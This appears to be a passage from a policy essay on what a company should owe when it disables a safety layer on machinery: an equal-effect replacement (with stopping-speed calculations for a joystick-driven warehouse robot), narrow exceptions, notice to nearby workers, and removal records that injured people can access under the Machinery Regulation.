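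The company would also have to provide a replacement of equal effect, which engineers can sometimes calculate. With its scanners on, the warehouse robot stops within 1.2 m from 2 m/s. If an employee drives it by joystick with the scanners muted and needs 1.5 seconds to react, the robot can stop within the same distance only from 0.7 m/s or less. If a person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the driver matches the scanners only at about 0.24 m/s, because the person covers 2.4 m before the driver begins to brake. That is close to 0.25 m/s, the usual speed limit for moving an industrial arm by hand control with a worker inside the fence. Both speeds calculated for the joystick assume an attentive driver, so the replacement would still be less dependable than the scanners.

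A mandate would need an exception for cases where the layer does more harm than good. Boeing's repaired software, for example, disables MCAS when its two sensors disagree. A company requesting an exception could submit a record from a layer that was left running but disconnected from the brakes.

People near the machine, including those on the next shift, need notice of the change. But a warning should not count as the replacement. The Machinery Regulation ranks information for users last, after safe design and protective measures, and a flashing light does not protect a visitor who does not know what it means.

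Finally, the company would have to record what it removed, who approved the removal and why, what replaced the layer, and when the layer was restored. This duty should begin during development, because the finished robot shows no trace of a layer that the manufacturer dropped before the first sale. Injured people should also be able to obtain the record. The Machinery Regulation does not clearly give them access to the logs it requires.
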